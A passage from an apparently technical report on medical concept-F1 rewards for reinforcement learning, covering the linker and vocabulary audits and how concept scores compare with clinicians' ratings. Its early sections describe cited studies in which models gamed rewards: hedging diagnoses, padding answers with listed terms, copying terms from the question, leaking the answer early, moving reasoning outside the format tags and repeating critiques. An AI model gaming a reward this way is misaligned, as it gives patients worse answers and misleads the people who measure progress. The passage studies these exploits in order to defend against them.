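Training on recall made the answers nearly four times as long and much worse, but F1 hardly moved because the gain in recall offset the loss of precision. Someone monitoring F1 alone would have missed both changes in the answers.

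### Bonuses for any term on a list

Some rewards give a bonus for each medical term in the answer that appears on a prepared list. They are easy to apply because they need no reference answer, but as a result the bonus does not depend on the question. The terms "pneumonia, effusion, fracture" add the same bonus whether the patient has all three conditions or none. A model can maximise such a reward by memorising one string of terms and adding it to every answer.

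Rubrics are tied to the question, so they should be harder to exploit this way, but an answer can still earn credit by naming things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this before training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the change in a rubric reward. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while paraphrasing alone raised it by about 1. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer could lose its key advice, gain one medical term and score higher.

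Training had the effect these edits suggest. The rubric score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so the result depends on its judgement as well as theirs. But judges from two model families, shown the medical answers without any criteria, also preferred the model from before this training.

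### Copying terms from the question

Reference answers often repeat concepts from the question, as "heparin for pulmonary embolism" did in the earlier example. An answer that says only "This patient has a pulmonary embolism" shares one of that reference's two concepts and has an F1 of 0.67. The correct one-word answer "heparin" also scores 0.67, while "warfarin for pulmonary embolism" scores 0.50.

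Multiple-choice questions make copying even easier, because the right answer is always in the prompt. If each of four options contains one concept, a model scores 0.25 on average by picking one at random and 0.40 by listing all four.

One fix is to remove the question's concepts from both sets before comparing them. Restating the embolism then scores zero, while "heparin" and "heparin for pulmonary embolism" both score 1.00. But this fails when the answer is in the question, for instance when a doctor asks which of a patient's five drugs to stop.

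### What models did in medical training

Diagnosis is the setting closest to the hedging example. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 959 pathology cases, which doctors diagnose from tissue samples. The model listed possible diagnoses, and a larger model judged whether the list included the right one. Hua and colleagues found that models used two hacks. They added rare diseases to every case, which led to diagnoses that were impossible for the patient's sex, and they gave descriptions vague enough to fit many diseases, which the judge accepted.

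Plain concept F1 prevents the second hack, because a broad category has a different CUI from the specific disease. The hierarchical scores described earlier allow it. In the drug hierarchy, naming the shared class scores 0.75 and naming the wrong drug scores 0.60. If a model assigns equal probability to three such drugs, naming one of them would score 0.73 on average, less than naming the class.

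Hua and colleagues also compared rewards for lists of diagnoses. One gave 1 if the right diagnosis was anywhere on the list and 0 otherwise, which is recall for a one-concept reference. With this reward, the model's lists averaged 9.56 diagnoses, and the prompt allowed ten. The alternative gave each position on the list a weight, with higher weights near the top and a total of 1, and the reward was the weight of the right diagnosis's position. The average reward is then a weighted average of the diagnoses' probabilities of being right. It can't exceed the highest of those probabilities, so listing several diagnoses never gives a higher average reward than listing only the most probable one.

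With position weights, the lists shortened to an average of 7.39 diagnoses and included the right one slightly more often (64.8% of cases, against 62.4%). The formula correctly predicted shorter lists, but it also implied that the model should name only one diagnosis. However, the prompt asked for several, and the model earned a small bonus for requesting tests that would tell them apart.

Models can also hack exact checks, though in a different way. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions. The model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer letter between another. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a broken format. Partway through training, the model began to state the answer at the start of its reasoning and cut the rest short. When the researchers penalised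 this, it used other wordings to reveal the answer just as early. Later it put its reasoning before the tags instead of between them.

These habits affected the part of the response that the reward checked only for format. They did not earn credit for wrong answers, since the answer letter still had to match. The trained model was also about 8 percentage points more accurate than a fine-tuned one on health questions from another exam. If a concept score covers only the final answer, the reasoning before it is just as open to these habits.

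Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added penalties for both habits. One applied when the reasoning resembled stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the other when too many words came before the reasoning tag. On exam questions like those in training, the share of responses with either habit fell from 23% to 5% for a Qwen model and from 11% to 6% for a Llama model. On questions from a different exam, it fell from 45% to 20% for Qwen but rose from 32% to 36% for Llama, whose accuracy also dropped. Each test used only 200 questions. The study detected the habits with the same phrase list and word count that it used for the penalties, so it would have missed a model that learned to give the answer away in new words.

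### Defences and the routes they close

| Defence | What it prevents | What still works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision term, as in F1 | Adding unlikely concepts | Hedging between likely ones, copying from the question |
| Extra weight on precision | Most hedging | Copying; it also discourages useful detail |
| Cap on bonuses | Endless lists of terms | The same few terms in every answer |
| Repetition penalty | Repeated wording | Lists of different concepts |
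| Minimum number of matches | Credit for one lucky match | Longer lists, which reach the minimum more easily |
| Removing the question's concepts | Copying | Hedging |
| Second signal, such as an LLM judge | Some errors that concepts don't capture | Whatever the judge also misses |
| Review by clinicians, kept out of training | Nothing during training, but it can reveal any of these | – |

F-beta, the general version of F1, can weight precision more heavily than recall. A number β sets the balance, and the threshold for adding a concept becomes the current score divided by (1 + β²). With β = 0.5, a second diagnosis in the opening example would need a probability above 0.40, so pneumonia at 0.3 no longer qualifies. The weight needs some tuning. *A²Search* (2025), which trained models on ambiguous general questions, varied how heavily its reward penalised a low F1. With a weight of 0.2 the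 model listed many answers, and with 0.8 it gave about one, even though some questions had several.

Length penalties have a similar drawback. *AffectGPT-R1* tried dividing the reward by one plus the number of words by which an answer exceeded the reference. Applied to recall, this would stop hedging in the opening example, because naming two diagnoses would earn 0.40 and naming one would earn 0.50. But the fullest of the heparin answers, which added alteplase and a warning about platelets, would score 0.25, compared with 0.57 under concept F1. Length penalties also don't always stop hedging. *MaskSearch* (2025) found that a model trained to answer general questions still listed candidate answers within the length that a penalty allowed.

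Kansal and Jha combined three defences. Their path reward is 1.2 times the coverage, plus 0.3 if the reasoning matches at least two of the path's entities. They cap the reward at 1.5 and reduce it for repetition. The cap has no effect at these settings, because full coverage and the bonus add up to exactly 1.5. A precision term would penalise naming irrelevant entities, but none of these three defences does.

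Repetition penalties matter more when the score counts repeated items separately. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded their similarity to human ones. The model wrote too many critiques when the score was based on recall, and eventually learned to repeat identical ones when it was based on F1. A score based on sets would have counted the identical critiques only once.

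A second signal helps less if it is just added to the first, because a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. Ryu and colleagues added two items to the checklist, one requiring everything in the answer to be necessary and the other requiring it to be correct, but GPT-5.4 still preferred the trained model's answers only 4.3% of the time. The same two requirements worked when they formed a precision score that was combined with recall, as in F1.

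*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reached a similar conclusion by grouping checklist items and giving credit only if every item in a group was satisfied. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9 without changing the items' wording, though the score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Making the answers 42% shorter left the score at 27.1. A length limit reduces how much a model can write, but it doesn't change which content earns credit.

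Another option is to penalise false content directly. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compared yes-or-no marking of checklist items with a version that also subtracted credit for incorrect content. Yes-or-no marking led to higher training rewards (about 0.79 against 0.75), but also to longer answers and a lower average on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5). Concept F1 can't single out false content because it penalises false and sensible additions equally.

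### Is a vocabulary harder to game than a learned reward?

Tanna and Jindal hypothesize that hedging and padding should work less well against concept F1 than against the usual alternative, a reward model trained on human preferences. Such reward models often favor fluent or confident writing, while concept F1 ignores fluency. Tanna and Jindal leave an adversarial test to future work.

Concept F1 probably doesn't reward fluency, since polished prose adds no concepts. But the threshold rule shows that it does reward hedging whenever the extra concept is likely enough to match the reference. A fixed formula still has one advantage over a learned reward model: anyone can calculate its weaknesses in advance, whereas a learned model's weaknesses usually emerge only after another model has exploited them.

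The missing test would also be easy to run. The editing experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* needed no training and would work equally well for concept F1. A researcher could take a few hundred answers, add the model's second choice of drug to each one or replace it with the diagnosis given in the question, and count how often the score went up.

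## Audits of the vocabulary and the linking software

The scores in the last two sections assumed a perfect entity linker. Real linkers fall well short of this, and Zeng and colleagues at the University of Bologna measured the gap. Of the 25 systems they reviewed, 17 had an explicit linker, most often scispaCy, and none of the 17 reported what share of its test questions the linker covered.

### How many links are correct

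Zeng and colleagues drew ten questions at random from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and ran scispaCy and MetaMap on the 40 answer options. They checked all 219 resulting links by hand. They counted a link as correct if the option expressed the linked concept in the same sense, generic if the option expressed the concept but it was clinically uninformative, and wrong otherwise.

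| Linker | Links | Correct | Generic | Wrong | Share correct | Options with a correct link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| scispaCy | 122 | 57 | 23 | 42 | 46.7% | 36 of 40 |
| MetaMap | 180 | 64 | 45 | 71 | 35.6% | 40 of 40 |

A filter by semantic type might remove the generic links, but even without them only 58% of scispaCy's links and 47% of MetaMap's would be correct. Keeping only the links that both programs agree on doesn't help much either. The counts imply that the two programs shared 83 links, of which 45 were correct and 20 wrong.

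Ten questions is a small sample, and answer options are hard to link because they are a few words long and have no surrounding text. A paragraph of medical advice should be easier to link. But many reference answers are as short as exam options, and an error in the reference affects the score of every answer to that question.

### Identical wording hides linking errors

A linking error does not always lower a concept score, because the same error in both texts still produces a match. Suppose the reference and the answer both use "AS" to mean aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If the linker assigns both to ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine, the codes are wrong but equal. If the answer instead spells out "aortic stenosis" and the linker codes it correctly, the two codes no longer match.

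To estimate the effect roughly, suppose the linker gives a term the right CUI with probability q, and its mistakes on different wordings are independent and rarely coincide. Two identical wordings then almost always match, while two different wordings of the same concept match with probability of about q². *LongBEL* (Remaki, Tannier and Gérardin, 2026) tested linkers on MedMentions, a set of research abstracts with UMLS concepts marked by hand. Even when given the position of every term, scispaCy linked only 53.8% of them correctly, so q² is about 0.29. The paper's own best single model reached 79.3%, which gives a q² of about 0.63.

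These estimates are too pessimistic for common synonyms such as "heart attack", which UMLS lists. But for less common ones, concept F1 behaves partly like string matching, the method it was meant to improve on. A model can raise its score by copying the reference author's phrasing, and a researcher who sees concept F1 rise after training can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain comes from better medical content.

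A linker can be more accurate without being more consistent. scispaCy ignores context when it looks up a term, so the same term always gets the same CUI. A linker that reads the surrounding text can correctly resolve an ambiguous abbreviation such as "AS", but it can also link the same concept differently in different places. In the *LongBEL* tests, a language model that read one sentence at a time linked 80.2% of concepts correctly at their first appearance in a document and 70.1% at later appearances. Letting it read the whole document and its own earlier links raised accuracy at later appearances to 78.4%. This method improves linking within a single document, but a concept score compares concepts across two.

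Errors can also create false matches. The same paper illustrates how a linker can mistake "PET" (pre-eclamptic toxaemia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy) for petechial haemorrhage (pinpoint bleeding). An answer of "PET" would then get full marks against a reference about petechial haemorrhage.

### When the linker misses a reference concept

Zeng and colleagues found that scispaCy linked at least one concept in the correct answer for 86.1% of MedQA test questions, and MetaMap did so for 98.2%. These figures include incorrect links, so they are upper limits on how often the reference is usable.

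With scispaCy, about one correct answer in seven would produce an empty reference set. Any model answer that names a concept would then score zero, and if every sampled answer scores zero, the question provides no training signal. If a model answer also has no concepts, its F1 is undefined. Setting it to 1 would reward the model for avoiding recognisable medical terms, while setting it to 0 or skipping the question would only lose that question's training signal.

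Losing one concept out of several is worse, because the wrong answer can then receive the higher reward. Suppose the reference is "Myocardial infarction: give aspirin and UFH". UFH is unfractionated heparin, the ordinary form of the drug, and a correct linker would give it the same CUI as "heparin".

| What the linker does with "UFH" | F1 of "Heart attack. Give aspirin and heparin." | F1 of "Heart attack. Give aspirin." |
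| --- | --- | --- |
| Links it to heparin | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Misses it | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Links it to something else | 0.67 | 0.80 |

In the last two rows, heparin counts as an extra concept, so GRPO trains the model to leave the drug out. Using only recall would avoid this penalty but would lead to the padding described earlier.

The choice of source vocabularies can cause many such gaps. QA-GNN, a 2021 question-answering system, used only DrugBank and a disease database. Its linker found no concept in 58.8% of the answer options in the MedQA test questions. When Zeng and colleagues restricted scispaCy to the same two sources, the average number of concepts per question fell from 67.5 to about one.

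QA-GNN's program inserted serine, an amino acid, as a placeholder when a question had no linked concept, and ethanol when an answer had none. Zeng and colleagues found this in the released code, and no paper they reviewed disclosed it. A reward program that put the same placeholder into every empty concept set would give an unlinked answer a perfect score against an unlinked reference.

### Ambiguous, overlapping and missing concepts

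Some errors come from the vocabulary itself. *Clinical Term Normalization Using Learned Edit Patterns and Subconcept Matching* (Kate, 2021) points out that UMLS lists "atrial fibrillation" under two CUIs: C0004238 for the heart rhythm disorder and C0344434 for the finding on an electrocardiogram. If the linker assigns one to the reference and the other to the answer, the two will not match. A filter that drops test results would delete the second concept.

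Kate worked with hospital discharge summaries in which annotators had marked problems, treatments and tests. In the test portion, only 62.37% of the marked terms exactly matched a name in UMLS, so a plain dictionary lookup would miss more than a third. For 2.70% of terms in the whole collection, the annotators found no suitable CUI. They had to split some other terms. For example, they split "left breast biopsy" into "left" and "breast biopsy", but they could also have split it into "left breast" and "biopsy", which would have given an entirely different set of concepts for the same phrase.

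UMLS also contains overlapping concepts. The tool *CUI-Curate* groups CUIs because a researcher looking for patients with heart failure needs a whole list of them, including those for chronic, congestive and left-sided heart failure. Concept F1 counts each of these as a different answer. Replacing every CUI on such a list with one shared code would fix this, but someone has to decide for each list which distinctions are safe to ignore. *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) gives a similar case from a linking benchmark, where "renal calculus" (a kidney stone) scores zero if the annotators chose "staghorn calculus" (a large branching kidney stone).

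Such near misses explain some of the errors in linker tests. In *SynCABEL*, Remaki, Gérardin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to link terms in Spanish case reports, and 67.0% of its codes matched the annotators'. When GPT-5.2 judged the mismatches, it counted some as clinically correct, either because the codes were redundant or because the model's choice was better than the annotators'. This raised the share of correct links to 72.6%, but that figure is approximate because GPT-5.2 agreed with a clinician on only about two thirds of a sample of 150 mismatches. A reward that compares CUIs with the reference would still count these valid links as errors.

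Missing concepts are harder to count. Zheng and colleagues looked for them by finding phrases that several existing names share. For example, "follicular dendritic cell sarcoma" and "interdigitating dendritic cell sarcoma" share the phrase "dendritic cell sarcoma", a broader concept that the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus lacked. The method proposed 7,223 missing concepts in five branches of SNOMED CT. Other vocabularies in UMLS contained 576 of them, and another 1,159 appeared in the research literature but not in UMLS. The remaining three quarters had no outside evidence to support them, and many may not be useful concepts.

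### Changing the UMLS release

SNOMED CT added 11,903 concepts and deactivated 3,035 in its January 2019 release, according to Zheng and colleagues. To see how such changes affect linking, Zeng and colleagues kept scispaCy's term detection the same and changed only the UMLS release. Moving from the first release of 2020 to the first of 2021 raised the average number of concepts per MedQA question from 57.7 to 71.8. Each later release they tried changed the set of linked concepts for at least 99.4% of questions.

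That percentage overstates the effect on a short reference answer, because a MedQA question is a long case description and counts as changed if even one of its dozens of concepts changes. If each concept had an independent 10% chance of changing, 99.8% of sets of 58 concepts would change, but only 27% of sets of three would. Still, the answer options also gained about a quarter more concepts between the same two releases.

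A new release therefore changes the reward for identical answers. Two research groups using different releases can train with the same questions, linker and formula and still reward different answers. They would often be unable to tell, because 84% of the papers in the review named no release, and the other four each named a different one.

Staying with an old release makes results repeatable but leaves out newer medicine. scispaCy comes with the first UMLS release of 2020, so it has no concept for nirmatrelvir, a Covid-19 drug that dates from 2021. If the reference answer recommends the drug, the model gets no credit for naming it and may lose credit, as in the heparin example.

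### Retraining two systems with an empty graph

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the choice of UMLS data affects accuracy. They retrained QA-GNN and GreaseLM, a similar system from 2022, on MedQA. Both combine a language model with a graph of UMLS concepts found in the question and answer options. They trained each system with graphs from four UMLS releases and two smaller sets of source vocabularies, then with an empty graph that contained only the placeholders. The figures below are averages over three runs.

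| System | Accuracy with six different UMLS graphs | Accuracy with an empty graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QA-GNN | 37.5% to 38.7% | 37.4% |
| GreaseLM | 37.7% to 39.3% | 36.7% |

QA-GNN did about as well without UMLS as with it. Without UMLS, GreaseLM scored a point lower than with its least helpful graph, so it may have benefited from the graphs. The original papers reported improvements of 0.8 and 0.5 points, which are no larger than the difference the choice of release can make.

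This experiment provides little evidence about whether linking errors matter in a reward. QA-GNN receives UMLS concepts as input, which a network can learn to ignore if they don't help, whereas a reward determines what the network learns. The experiment is more useful for showing that an improvement in a system that includes UMLS may come from another part of the system. A test of a concept reward therefore needs a comparison that changes only the concepts, such as the same training with token F1 as the reward.

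### Whether language models link better

Language models recognise far more medical phrasing than a dictionary does, but they are poor at recalling codes. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) explains that a model can only memorise which identifier belongs to a term, because an arbitrary identifier has no connection with the term's meaning. It cites an accuracy of 8% for GPT-4o on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of the signs of disease. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier and Platt, 2025) found that exposure to an identifier was the strongest predictor of whether a model linked the term correctly. Chouayfati and colleagues first tried MedGemma, a medical language model, to assign CUIs for their patient dataset, but it produced codes that don't exist, so they switched to QuickUMLS with a fixed UMLS release.

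Larger models still produce invalid codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on assigning SNOMED CT codes to terms in discharge summaries. Between 11% and 19% of the codes they wrote did not exist in the current US release. A lookup can catch these, but not existing codes assigned to the wrong term. When the terms were already marked, the best model gave the right code for 45% of them.

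Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing linker, and they used its software to help relabel the test documents. They acknowledge that this favours their system, so its first place is weak evidence that it links terms better. KIRI, an open-source dictionary-based linker, is a more informative comparison. It scored an F1 of 78% when it had to find the terms as well as link them, compared with 61% for the best language model.

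Giving a model a short list of candidates from the vocabulary removes most invented codes, but the effect on accuracy varies. In *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, 20 candidates per term raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 85%. Born and colleagues offered five candidates, and the best model's F1 fell to 23%. They used an untuned, general-purpose search method, so the right code may often have been missing from the list.

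Language models link terms more accurately when researchers train them for the task and restrict their output to names in the vocabulary. *LongBEL* reports 79.3% on MedMentions with such a model, and 80.6% with four versions of it combined. In *Recognition and linking of discontinuous named entities in healthcare*, the best language model correctly linked 617 of 734 marked terms (84%), but a much simpler comparison of text embeddings linked 603.

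The remaining errors are concentrated on rare concepts. The linker in *SynCABEL* correctly linked 82.2% of MedMentions terms whose concept had appeared in its training documents and 49.0% of the rest. Songsiritat's system, which led a public SNOMED CT benchmark in October 2026, has the same weakness. Its training notes covered about 3% of the eligible concepts. The system scored 0.54 on the benchmark, which measures the overlap between the text that the system and the annotators marked for each concept, averaged over concepts. Agreement between human annotators was about 0.85.

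A linker may also do worse on a new kind of text. When *LongBEL*'s model was trained on Spanish case reports instead of MedMentions, its accuracy on MedMentions fell from 79.3% to 56.8%. The benchmarks here use abstracts, case reports and hospital notes, so a researcher scoring a chatbot's advice would have to measure the linker's accuracy again on that kind of text.

Better linking also takes longer. The *LongBEL* model processed 15 terms a second, while scispaCy processed 147. Scoring 64 answers with ten terms each would take about 42 seconds instead of 4. Training repeats this scoring at every step.

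### Whether the errors average out

A reward doesn't have to be right every time. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward programs and found that models tolerate a good deal of random error. For a reward of 1 or 0, random errors multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

While J is positive, training still pushes the model in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, so J was 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, so a positive J doesn't guarantee that training will work.

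Linking errors depend on the wording, so they are not random in this sense. If the linker misreads "UFH" once, it will probably misread it in the next thousand answers too, and sampling more answers doesn't cancel the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference by adding faults to a program that checked arithmetic. When the checker rejected right answers written in a certain format, the models learned to avoid the format and ended up about as accurate as with a correct checker. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models wrote imitation Python code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

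Missed synonyms resemble the format fault because the model can avoid them by using the reference's wording, so they should mostly slow training. Generic links are closer to the "Certainly" fault because, without a semantic filter, adding a word such as "therapy" to every answer can raise the average F1 if enough references contain it.

When the linking software misses a concept in the reference, the model can't exploit the error, but it can learn to omit correct content. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparable case in mathematics, in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%.

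For common drugs and diseases, other questions whose references the software links correctly may well outweigh these errors. A rare disease may have only one or two such questions, and linkers are most often wrong on rare concepts. The size of the effect for concept F1 remains uncertain because most evidence on faulty rewards comes from mathematics and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a reward program's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. For a concept reward, that would mean checking the links by hand, as in the Bologna audit, and counting rare concepts separately.

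## Comparisons of concept scores with clinicians' judgements

Linking errors and blind spots would matter less if clinicians still generally preferred the answers with higher concept scores. Researchers can test this by asking clinicians to rate a set of answers, scoring the same answers by program, and calculating how well the ratings and scores agree. Few have done so with a UMLS-based score, so some of the evidence comes from scores that compare words or radiology findings.

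### MEDCON, a concept score for clinical notes

*ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MEDCON, the best-known UMLS concept score. Its dataset contains 207 role-played doctor-patient conversations, each paired with a reference clinical note. A language model writes a note from the transcript, and MEDCON measures whether the note mentions the right medical concepts.

MEDCON is a standard concept F1 score on a scale of 0 to 100. QuickUMLS finds the concepts by matching strings against the names in UMLS, and a filter keeps seven semantic groups: anatomy, chemicals and drugs, devices, disorders, genes and molecular sequences, phenomena, and physiology. The filter leaves out the procedures group, which contains operations and diagnostic tests, so a note can include an order for the wrong scan without losing points.

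The score also ignores whether a condition is present or absent, as Yim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. This omission is serious in clinical notes, which routinely list symptoms the patient does not have. But Yim and colleagues intended MEDCON to be used with other measures, and averaged it with ROUGE and two learned measures of similarity, including BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words in context.

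Their results include some outputs that no sensible system would produce. The table shows scores on 40 test conversations.

| Text scored against the reference note | MEDCON | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's note | 57.78 | 45.97 |
| The whole transcript, copied | 55.65 | 30.61 |
| Note from the best fine-tuned model | 48.23 | 48.62 |
| Another patient's note | 33.30 | 40.47 |

A copy of the transcript scored almost as high on MEDCON as GPT-4's note and higher than anything the fine-tuned models wrote. No doctor could use it as a note, since it is more than twice as long and still in the form of a conversation. But it contains the right patient's facts, and it scored far higher on MEDCON than a note about someone else. ROUGE-L reverses that order, probably because notes share headings and stock phrases. MEDCON's order is better on content, but the wrong patient's note still scored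 33, partly because the program had picked the patient whose conversation shared the most UMLS concepts.

### Correlations with clinicians' ratings

*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of MEDCON with physicians' judgements. GPT-4 summarised radiology reports, patients' questions and hospital progress notes. Ten physicians compared its summaries with those of medical experts, without knowing which was which. Five of them judged 100 pairs for each task, marking which summary was more complete, which contained less false information and which was more concise.

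Of the four automatic scores in the study, MEDCON and BERTScore correlated most strongly with the judgements about false information, but only at about 0.2. (This is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when the orders are opposite.)

MEDCON measured how similar GPT-4's summary was to the expert's, so Van Veen and colleagues correlated it with the size of the physicians' preference, whichever summary they preferred. If GPT-4 corrected an expert's mistake, MEDCON fell and the preference for GPT-4's summary grew, which counted as agreement between MEDCON and the physicians. Even the correlation of 0.2 therefore does not mean that physicians tended to prefer summaries with a higher MEDCON.

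Physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of comparisons and the expert's in 19%, and rated the rest as equal. The experts' summaries also contained invented information more often (12% of samples, against 5% for GPT-4's). A concept score counts any departure from the reference as an error, so a model cannot raise its score by improving on the reference.

In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) collected answers from 28 AI systems to 100 patients' questions about a hospital stay. Three medical students rated each of the 2,800 answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman then ranked the systems by the students' ratings and by each automatic score. BERTScore, using reference answers written by clinicians, had a Kendall correlation of 0.56 with the students' ranking on whether the answers addressed the question. If there are no ties, the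 two rankings put about 78% of pairs of systems in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, reached 0.44, or about 72% of pairs. Soni and Demner-Fushman also tested MEDCON but do not name it among the scores that agreed best.

Ranking systems is easier than ranking single answers, because each system's score is averaged over 100 questions and many errors on single answers cancel out. Soni and Demner-Fushman accordingly found closer agreement for systems than for single answers. A reward has to rank single answers, because GRPO compares a handful of answers from one model to one question. These answers usually differ much less than answers from 28 systems, which makes them harder to rank.

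When Soni and Demner-Fushman used the patient's question and the relevant sentences from the patient's record as the reference, instead of the clinicians' answers, BERTScore's correlation turned negative. Some of the disagreement came from the students, since all three chose the same label for only 40% of answers.

Plain word overlap can also track clinicians' preferences. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) tested BLEU and ROUGE-L on reports of cone-beam CT scans, a type of three-dimensional X-ray common in dentistry. The scores had correlations of −0.53 to −0.56 with clinicians' preference rankings, negative presumably because the best report has the lowest rank. *MedBench v5* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, found a correlation of only 0.26 between its automatic scores and human ratings of 440 open answers. Since word overlap sometimes reaches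 a correlation of about 0.5 in magnitude without any medical vocabulary, a similar correlation for concept F1 would not show that matching concepts had added anything.

### Rewording correct answers

A good score should give a correct answer full marks however it is worded. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) tested this with 63 open-ended questions about HIV and expert-checked reference answers. They had GPT-4o reword the reference answers without changing their meaning, then used scispaCy to find medical terms in both versions and calculated F1, counting two terms as a match if they shared a synonym.

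| Version of the score | Average F1 of reworded correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No synonyms | 0.47 |
| Synonyms from SNOMED CT | 0.49 |
| Synonyms from WordNet, a database of general English | 0.50 |
| Synonyms from GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| Synonyms from GPT-4o, with lemmatization | 0.53 |

Lemmatization reduces words such as "diagnosed" and "diagnosing" to one base form. Without synonyms, the score was 0.53 below the maximum. It was 0.02 higher with SNOMED CT and 0.06 higher with the best version.

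The most likely reason for the small gain is that few of the mismatches involved medical synonyms. One reference named *Cryptosporidium parvum* as "the most likely causal organism", and the reworded version called it the organism "most likely responsible". The Latin name stayed the same, as it would in almost any rewording, because the parasite has no everyday synonym. Only the ordinary words differed, and scispaCy often marks such words as terms unless a filter removes them. This would also explain why a general English database did at least as well as SNOMED CT, and why merging word forms brought a further gain. A medical vocabulary also lists names, so it is little help when an answer describes a condition instead of naming it.

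Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues chose the last version in the table, which they called MedSynF1, because it gave the highest score to correct answers. But a program that gave every answer full marks would do best by that criterion. A fair comparison would also include wrong answers, to check that looser matching does not raise their scores equally.

MedSynF1 was much lower on answers that models wrote themselves. The table compares these scores with GPT-4o's ratings of the medical knowledge in the same answers.

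| Source of the answers | Knowledge rating (out of 5) | MedSynF1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded references | 4.93 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.49 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.43 | 0.17 |
| Meditron 3 (70 billion parameters) | 3.90 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 2.13 | 0.15 |

The researchers included the small Llama model to provide examples of poor answers. One of its answers said that patients need HIV drugs less often as the amount of virus rises. Yet it scored only 0.02 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

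Answer length explains much of the disagreement between concept scores and clinicians' judgements. Gemini correctly diagnosed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection, but it also explained its reasoning and scored 0.20. If the reference contained only one concept, an answer with that concept and eight others would have an F1 of 0.20. The prompt asked for brief answers, but the models' answers still varied greatly in length.

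Four clinicians rated nine of the answers. Their ratings of medical knowledge correlated at 0.235 with MedSynF1 and at 0.69 with GPT-4o's ratings. With only nine answers, a rough 95% interval for MedSynF1's correlation runs from −0.5 to 0.8, so there could be no relation or a strong one. The researchers picked the nine answers to cover a wide range of GPT-4o's scores, which tends to raise GPT-4o's correlation. The rewording test is stronger evidence against MedSynF1 than this comparison.

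### Concept F1 beside AlignScore

Some researchers combine concept F1 with a score for whole statements. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Low-Rank Adapted Vision–Language Models for Radiology Image Captioning*, Hoque, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) use a factuality score for medical image captions that combines UMLS concept F1 with AlignScore, which uses a trained model to estimate whether one text supports another.

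The results of the two measures should differ in predictable ways. Suppose the reference caption is "chest CT showing a mass in the right lung, no effusion". Its five concepts are CT, chest, mass, right lung and effusion.

| Caption | Concept F1 | Does the reference support it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest CT showing an effusion, no mass in the right lung | 1.00 | No |
| Chest CT | 0.57 | Yes |

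The first caption gets a perfect concept F1 score even though it reverses both findings, an error for which a good support measure would give it a low score. The second is true but useless because it leaves out the findings, which would lower its concept F1 but not its support score. Using both measures catches more errors than using either alone, but combining them into one number hides which kind of error a model made.

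Hoque and colleagues fine-tuned and compared ten models on a dataset of 116,635 images. The best scored 0.516 for relevance, a measure of general similarity to the reference, but only 0.118 for factuality. An older model scored 0.325 for relevance and 0.028 for factuality. Captions can evidently resemble the reference in general meaning while getting few of its facts right. AlignScore is not a settled standard for facts either. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's tests, its ranking of systems correlated at 0.39 with the students' ranking, a weaker correlation than ROUGE-1 had.

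### Adding errors to correct reports

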